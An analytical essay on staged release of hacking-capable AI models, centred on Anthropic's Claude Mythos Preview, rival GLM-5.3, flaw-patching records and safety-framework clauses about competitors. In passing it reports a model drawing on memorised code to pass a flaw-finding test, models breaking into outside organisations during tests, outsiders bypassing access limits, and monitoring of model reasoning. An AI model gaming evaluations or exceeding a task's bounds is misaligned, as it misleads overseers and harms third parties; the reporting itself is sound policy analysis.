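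### "Someone else will do it"

A developer might still argue that it may as well release a capability first, since someone else will release it anyway. This argument works only if the other release is nearly certain and would cause about the same harm at about the same time. Often it is true only that someone will release something similar in a few months. In that case, the developer that goes first is responsible for the harm its release causes during those months.

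The developer's own release may also push rivals to hurry and show customers and researchers what to build next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about countries and companies that join a race to artificial general intelligence in order to make it safer. It argues that joining makes the race more dangerous, even if the race would happen anyway. A faster race leaves less time to evaluate risks and forecast what new systems will be able to do, which is much of safety research. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work and into making models more capable.

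If every lab reasons this way, five labs might all release a model that none of them would have released alone, and each could truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed little. This gives the labs a good reason to agree on restraint, but it is a weak justification for any one lab's decision to release. The argument also sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

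A careful developer might make a similar but better argument, that people will use some model of this kind and are safer with one that has good filters and monitoring. This is a claim about improving the outcome, so it needs evidence that users would otherwise have chosen something worse and that the developer's safeguards work. The argument is fairly convincing about ordinary customers once a careless rival sells a comparable product, but much less convincing about attackers, who have little reason to prefer the model with better monitoring.

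Even a good forecast of a rival's release doesn't justify releasing a model to everyone today. A lab that expects a comparable open-weight model in four months can give maintainers those four months to fix flaws, then decide again when the rival's model is released. By then it will know how many flaws remain unfixed and whether the rival's model is as capable as people expected.

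## The test case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave it only to organisations that protect important software. Less than five months later, a Chinese rival published the weights of a model with similar hacking ability. The case is the fullest test so far of giving defenders a head start, because Anthropic published counts of the flaws that early users found, and outsiders have checked some of them.

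### The announcement in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for the model's early users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

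Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so they had it by March at the latest.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try new safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model first. Wider release therefore depended on whether the safeguards worked, which Anthropic had yet to learn, as it should in a staged deployment. But Anthropic did not say how effective the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not tell when it had met its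 condition.

### The unauthorised users

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private Discord group got around the restriction on its first day, 7 April, partly because one of them was an outside contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity went beyond those systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

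This was a much smaller failure than a leak of the weights, because the model stayed on servers where Anthropic could close accounts and the group does not seem to have attacked anyone. But vetting an organisation does not vet everyone who can log in through it or its suppliers. If a few curious people could get in through a contractor, a state intelligence service could plausibly do the same more discreetly. Defenders may therefore have had a shorter head start over the most capable attackers than over everyone else.

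### Two versions in June

In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access if they met its security requirements.

Later in June, Anthropic released the same class of model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted users. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide in its first weeks after the US government blocked foreign access, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports.

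Anthropic's public release came about a month after it said that nobody had adequate safeguards. It may have finished its work on the safeguards in that time, since the May update promised a general release in the near future. The favourable tests of Claude's safeguards by Fasano and colleagues came later and were done inside Anthropic. Without a published standard, it is hard to say whether the safeguards had become good enough or Anthropic had become more willing to accept their faults.

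The two versions narrowed the restraint. After June, the model's ability to break into computers no longer delayed access for customers who wanted help with ordinary programming. Anthropic widened access for security work too on 6 October, when it opened a programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### What defenders found and repaired

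Anthropic claims that it and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Most partners each found hundreds in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model.

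Separately, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. These results are more informative because Anthropic also reported how many of the flaws people had checked and repaired. The table covers the flaws rated high or critical as of 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
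| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 without checking them first, because the maintainers asked it to. Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws reported to them, or about 1% of those the model had flagged. The Cloud Security Alliance gives totals for flaws of every severity by the same date: 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches.

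Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fix, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Finally, many maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

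An outside count about three months later suggests that the first explanation is insufficient. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic now claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the findings in the ledger, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which Garrity could not reconcile with the 202 fixes. By then the 90 days had run out, or nearly run out, for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them.

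The dashboard's total implies that maintainers added about 23 patches a week between the two counts. At that rate, they would need about a year and a half to deal with the reports they already had, and most of the findings had not yet reached them. Anthropic attributes the backlog to the human review that each finding needs before it is reported. Findings can become outdated during this delay. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

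The headline figures probably overstate how dangerous the flaws were. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because rejecting a report takes much less time than repairing a flaw, so rejections will pile up first. However, when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received five findings from the model, only one turned out to be a vulnerability.

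Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's own ledger, so they are hard to dismiss as a rival's estimate, even though his employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws and competes with Anthropic's lists for attention. A more serious limitation is that the figures may leave out what partners found in their own products. Garrity describes the 26,153 as the total for Project Glasswing, but the number seems to continue Anthropic's count for open-source projects, which stood at 23,019 in May.

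Those products may account for most of the benefit. Mozilla's 271 repairs in one browser exceed the ledger's total for 113 open-source projects. Anthropic also says that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an employee to fix it the same day, while a volunteer may have to read an outsider's report after work. Anthropic uses the same reason to explain how business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that any company could buy.

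This record fits well with the earlier calculation, in which changing how fast maintainers worked mattered more than a similar change in when the rival arrived. For open-source software, Anthropic could have made better use of the same months by paying for more people to check and repair flaws. Its $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for finding more flaws.

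### GLM-5.3 and its two-week preview

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model highly capable at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use the model on controlled systems in the meantime. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with GLM-5.3, according to a press report reposted by TraeAI. Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later, after its own safety review.

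Z.ai announced the model in advance and gave some defenders early access, but it is doubtful that this delay counts as a stage under the tests for staged deployment. Z.ai fixed the length of the wait beforehand and kept to it, and outside tests later found the model's safeguards weak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. It also reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, had already been available to the public under another name, so those users did not know what they were testing.

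Two weeks would have been enough to patch an average serious flaw if maintainers had received the report on the first day, but it left no time for users to install the patch. The two-week preview therefore added little to the time defenders had already had with Mythos Preview, though it gave them a date to work towards.

### How close the rival came

GLM-5.3 was close to Anthropic's models at some hacking tasks and well behind at others. The result depends heavily on who ran the test and which Claude model they compared it with.

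| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for Chrome (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program | 4 of 100 tasks | Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular | Attacks with many dependent steps | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |

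eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's figures, and Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* covers the tests by Irregular, an AI security company. Z.ai and Anthropic got very different percentages on ExploitBench, probably because Anthropic counted only exploits that worked from start to finish.

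In Anthropic's Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 12% and Mythos Preview scored 14%. If each attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the test gives no good reason to think Mythos Preview was better. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, at building exploits, which suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model but not with its newer one.

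Good scores on known flaws can also reflect memorisation. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised in training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation would not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison. Nor can it explain one of Anthropic's sessions, in which GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit from them.

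The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that does not compete with Z.ai as Anthropic does, published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. Counting back four months from August puts GLM-5.3 at about the level those systems had reached in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found would put it at their level in January or February, before Mythos Preview. On his measure, defenders may have had longer than Anthropic thinks.

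### How long the head start lasted

A little over 20 weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Partners who had the model before the announcement had some weeks more, and organisations that joined on 2 June had about 12 weeks. Defenders outside the programme had no time with the model, but they benefited when a partner patched software they used.

Twenty weeks is close to the 24 that Landolt and colleagues found best in their simulations. Users in those simulations took about nine weeks to install a patch, and Anthropic reports that maintainers needed two weeks to write one. If both figures held, maintainers had to receive a report by about mid-June for most users to be safe when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The organisations that joined on 2 June had about ten days to find and report a flaw. Many of the flaws Anthropic reported later in the summer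 will have reached maintainers too late.

Other companies had comparable models well before August, but they did not publish the weights. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks end to end. Because OpenAI could still monitor its users and cut them off, GPT-5.5 shortened Anthropic's technical lead much more than it shortened the defenders' head start.

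Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 seems to have been the first to come close. When Z.ai released its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in June, CAISI (2026) rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. AISI reached a similar result on short tasks but rated GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. In July, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

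### Could public models have done the same work?

Security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the special status of Mythos Preview was mostly publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that the model finds flaws better than others do. He also complains that hardly anyone had patched the flaws and that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) makes the milder point that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. It cites a claim by Aisle, which sells AI security tools, that its own system beat Mythos in several tests.

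Anthropic concedes part of this, writing in its May update that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla found ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, which is evidence that Mythos Preview was better, but its staff had practised on Opus 4.6 and may have searched harder the second time. AISI's result is better evidence against Schneier's flat denial, since AISI does not sell either model and Mythos Preview was the first to finish both of its simulated attacks. But those simulations test whether a model can carry out an attack, and Schneier was writing about finding flaws.

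An attacker needs a working exploit, while a maintainer can repair a flaw without one, although an exploit helps prove that the flaw is serious. If public models were already good at finding flaws and Mythos Preview was mainly better at exploiting them, defenders could have done much of their work without it. But the case for keeping it from attackers would be stronger, because it would have given them the ability they lacked. The criticism that public models were good enough therefore applies more to Anthropic's choice to share the model with partners than to its choice to withhold it from everyone else.

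Another criticism is that Anthropic guarded against the wrong attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime. A criminal group would gain more from a private model that helps with every stage of an attack, from breaking in to staying hidden, than from one that excels at writing exploits. By his account, GLM-5.2 was already good enough to provide that help in June. If he is right, the head start covered advanced exploits, but for the everyday work of fraud and extortion it had largely ended two months before GLM-5.3.

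A commentator at Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should focus on defending systems. This is reasonable advice for the long run, since anyone with enough hardware can now run GLM-5.3. But even defenders who expect bad actors to get dangerous models eventually can use a few months' delay, and most of the repairs the commentator wants would have to be made during that delay.

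### Did the announcement spur rivals?

Z.ai may have learned what to build from Anthropic's announcement. At launch, it compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

The timing gives this reading little support. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview too closely for OpenAI to have built it in response. Irregular had also seen models make progress on its multistage attacks since GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the ability was spreading before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai got no closer to the frontier after April, at least by CAISI's figures. GLM-5.2 matched a US model from four months earlier, and two months later GLM-5.3 was again about four months behind.

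The announcement may have sped up Z.ai even though its lag held steady. The frontier jumped in April, so Z.ai had to move quickly to stay four months behind, and without the announcement it might have fallen further back. Whether the announcement helped much depends largely on where the hacking skill came from. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill comes from its general ability to write and reason about code. Z.ai's launch post, as quoted by KrASIA, similarly describes "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", which fits poorly with Axios' account of special training. If the skill mostly comes with better coding, Z.ai would have gained it by pursuing programmers as paying customers, whatever Anthropic announced. The announcement would have been more useful to Z.ai if the skill took deliberate practice on hacking.

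Rivals would have learned at least as much from a general release in April as from the announcement. The announcement could therefore have hurried Z.ai only if the alternative was secrecy, and a programme with more than 50 organisations would probably not have stayed secret for long.

### What one case can show

Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented, because nobody knows how many would have occurred if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Comparing attacks before and after August will not answer this either. If attacks stay rare, defenders may have repaired the right flaws, criminals may be slow to adopt a large and expensive model, or Saxe may be right that a lack of exploits was never what held criminals back. If attacks surge, they might have surged earlier and done more damage without the delay.

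The case is better evidence on narrower questions. It shows that a leading lab could keep a model from the public for about two months and then sell a safeguarded version, and that no open-weight developer published a clearly equal model during that time. It also shows that access limited to selected users can leak on the first day. Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, at least in open-source software, where maintainers fixed only a small fraction of what the model found before a comparable model became public. The delay was probably useful, mainly to companies that could repair their own products quickly, but the count of 10,000 flaws is a poor measure of that benefit.

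Researchers could get a better measure by testing GLM-5.3 on old versions of the software and counting how many of the flaws that defenders repaired before the end of August it can exploit. The head start may have mattered for those it can. They would have to exclude flaws that somebody would have fixed anyway, like the 18 in Garrity's count, and flaws whose details were already public when Z.ai trained the model, since it might have learned about them in training. Anthropic has made this easier by publishing cryptographic fingerprints of some unpatched flaws, which will let it prove later what it knew in April. Researchers would also need the partners' repair records, most of which are still private.

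## Whether rivals copy restraint or take advantage of it

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic lost influence if rivals only used those months to catch up, but if they also began to restrict their own strongest models, its restraint may have lowered risks it doesn't control. Both can happen at once, because a company can copy a rival's access programme and still release a better model.

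### The race to the top

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for the claim that responsible practice at a leading lab pushes rivals to adopt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that rivals can adopt safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He emphasizes competition for staff most. When an engineer with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

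This can only work for practices that candidates can see. An engineer can easily find out whether a company vets the users of its hacking models, but not how well its misuse filters work. Rivals therefore have more reason to copy the visible form of a practice than its quality. For instance, Z.ai's short preview of GLM-5.3 looked a little like Anthropic's, but outside testers found the model's safeguards weak.

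The evidence about hiring is Amodei's own recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism. But he points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

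Customers can also push against restraint. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, recounts how the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to relax its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but rivals could still see from the dispute that a company may lose a very large customer over a visible restriction.

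The opposing claim, that rivals use the time to catch up, relies on a much simpler mechanism. If the leader waits two months, a lab that is two months behind can catch up by carrying on as before. It doesn't have to react to the leader's restraint or even know about it. To show that a rival took advantage in a stronger sense, a critic would need evidence that it sped up because the leader had slowed down.

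### Restricted models at OpenAI and Google

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's two closest American competitors were also limiting access to models that are good at hacking.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it restricted | Who got it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | The highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber |
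| 1 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | A small group of testers |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners in Fairwind |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Some of Fairwind's 650 or more partners |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less often, so that defenders could test their own systems. It offered the model only through Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies people and organisations and sorts them into tiers. According to an AFP report in The Standard, OpenAI said the programme covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The same announcement criticised Anthropic's approach without naming the company, saying OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted more automated checks that would admit as many legitimate defenders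 as possible. It later limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users as well. The two companies disagreed about how many defenders to admit and how to choose them, but both kept their most permissive hacking models from the public.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra more by capability than by user. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for hacking in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said Astra could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. During testing, the model found two unknown flaws and combined them in one attack. OpenAI planned a broad release but reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group. The rollout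 began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI announced that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access "over the coming days".

A few days is too short a stage to reveal much about misuse, so the general release was close to an ordinary launch with strong filters. The main restriction was on the hacking features, but OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Fried reports that the company also acknowledged the limits would prevent some defenders from finding and repairing flaws.

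Google was more cautious about its general model. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that only selected cybersecurity partners got Argon at first. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan will follow, but Google gave no date. Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) says the first users must use phishing-resistant logins, control which employees can use the model, log its use, and not share or resell access. These rules address the kind of weakness that let outsiders reach Mythos Preview through a contractor, although they are also normal security practice.

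Google switched off Argon's restrictions on hacking tasks for these partners and its own staff, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Before the wider release, it was strengthening protections against misuse and hidden instructions in outside data, monitoring the model's reasoning for signs that it was going beyond its task, and hardening the environments where it tests models. Google had set no date for that release, which made it easier to wait until the work was done.

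It is unclear how long Google restricted access to Argon. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that on 18 November a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, replaced Argon in the Gemini app's menu for paying users, which implies that those users already had Argon. But Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Argon was still available only to Fairwind organisations. If Webtekno is right, the restricted stage lasted less than seven weeks.

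### Imitation, shared danger or government pressure

Similar restrictions are weak evidence of copying, because companies with similar models face similar dangers. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have planned and trained GPT-5.4-Cyber in the week after that announcement, though it may have decided then how narrowly to release it. Google had more time to learn from others. It started Fairwind almost five months after Project Glasswing, and only a day after OpenAI announced the limits on Astra.

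Anthropic may also have borrowed from OpenAI. It began with organisations it had picked itself, but the programme it opened to security professionals in October was closer to what OpenAI had argued for in April. If Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, a rival's criticism improved the leader's practice and helped the smaller defenders whom Project Glasswing had left out.

A clearer case of copying involves outside evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, responded by publicly promising the same. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind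 also expressed support for Amodei's proposal. But general support requires no action, and even Altman's promise is worth much less than evaluators who have found a problem and delayed a release.

Shared danger explains the hacking restrictions better. OpenAI limited Astra after its own tests put the model at the highest level of a framework the company first published in 2023. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists accidents, disclosed between July and September 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations, mostly during security tests. A company whose model has broken into another organisation's servers has good reasons of its own to be careful with the next model. KTVU also reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers raised safety concerns.

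Governments added some pressure. The Standard mentions press reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met the heads of major banks in April about the dangers of Mythos Preview. In June the government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, so every American lab knew that officials might intervene after a launch. According to Inc. Russia, Google also takes part in a voluntary procedure that gives US agencies access to models before release. But President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Government pressure can therefore help explain why companies vet users and let officials test models, but not why they delay training.

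The same problem affects the best-known example of the race to the top, the frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order is consistent with imitation, but Dubach replies that the companies may have developed similar frameworks in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. There was some pressure, since sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies. But OpenAI published its framework five months before the summit, so that promise can't explain it. Anthropic probably influenced the form of the other two frameworks, and perhaps their timing, though it is hard to say how much later they would have appeared without its example.

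Dubach suggests comparing how quickly rivals adopt each other's safety practices with how quickly they match each other's model abilities. Based on evidence up to May 2026, he thought abilities were spreading faster. Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to Anthropic, at least in the United States, where OpenAI and Google both restricted models as their hacking abilities grew. The evidence from open-weight developers is much less favorable. CAISI estimates that Z.ai reached about the level of Mythos Preview in four months, and Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks.

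### What rivals did while Anthropic waited

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview from the public. Customers who wanted the strongest available model in May could buy it from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. Critics predict this outcome, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's restraint caused the release, since OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 long before April.

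On Epoch AI's index, a developer that makes no progress for four months falls nearly five points behind rivals that keep pace with the frontier, several times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Anthropic still made progress between February and June, because its own staff could use Mythos Preview to build later models. It lost sales and public standing by delaying, but probably much less of its technical lead. Amodei's phrase "model lead" could mean a lead in the models Anthropic could sell or in those it could build.

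### Clauses about competitors

Developers have prepared for rivals that don't show restraint. The frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all let the company take fewer precautions if competitors are less careful or too close behind.

OpenAI's is the most specific. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers the case in which another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in a dangerous field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that field, if it meets four conditions:

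- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk in effect requires displacement to be close to 100%. If OpenAI's stricter safeguards still prevent some attacks that the rival's model would not enable, lowering those safeguards adds to the harm. This will often be true of amateurs, who are slower to switch models than professionals. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it would do so while a competitor was winning its customers.

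OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it cannot simply match the rival's safeguards, but the least careful frontier developer could still lead all the others to weaken theirs. GLM-5.3 may already qualify as a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra only days after Z.ai published the model's weights, so it does not seem to have used the clause in that case.

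Google DeepMind's clause is looser, because it requires no particular act by a rival to take effect and sets no lower limit on Google's safeguards. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers apply them, and that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Theft of model weights illustrates the reasoning. If thieves can take a comparable model from a poorly secured lab, Google's security still protects its property but does little to keep the capability from criminals.

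Anthropic's version has changed the most. From October 2024, the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Dubach cites a Time report that Anthropic said the new framework "can and will change".

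OpenAI can relax only if a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic, on Semafor's account, can decline to pause if a rival is close, however careful that rival is. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. If two careful labs both followed Anthropic's rule and were level, neither would have to stop, even if both thought the danger was too high.

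There is a decent argument for clauses that let a developer drop its commitments when rivals don't follow them. In the two-team race model, a careful team made disaster more likely by slowing down against a completely reckless rival. A company that promises to stop whatever its rivals do may also break the promise when it becomes hard to keep, so a conditional promise could be more honest. But the clauses weaken the claim that a leader can start a race to the top, because commitments that lapse when rivals don't follow can hardly raise those rivals' standards.

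### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced or described several delays at Anthropic, which press reports often ran together.

| Measure | What it holds up | How long | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
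| Hold on general release | Public launch of new frontier models | Until the misuse filters improve | The filters did not meet the standard for more capable models |
| Limits on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | While testing and work on controls continued | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in research on more capable ones | 14 days | A first step towards limiting AI that improves itself |

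Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei accurately on the release hold and the limits on staff, but mistakenly applies the six-week delay to the release of the latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay in training, although the headline refers to a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release hold.

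Each delay affects rivals differently. The release hold gives them a chance to win customers now but does little to reduce Anthropic's technical lead. The later training start doesn't affect customers this year but could reduce that lead in 2027. Limits on internal use slow Anthropic's own research, as the 14-day wait is meant to do, although Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and other safety work is exempt from the wait. Only the release hold is staged deployment in the strict sense, because Anthropic has made wider access depend on how well its filters work.

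Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The staff moves are better evidence of a real sacrifice than the delay alone, because those employees include senior leaders from the technical teams. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, roughly twice Anthropic's August lead over OpenAI but well within the margin of error.

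However, rivals can't easily check that the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stopped in time only if each could quickly see that the other had stopped. A delay that only Anthropic can confirm therefore gives its rivals little reason to slow down too.

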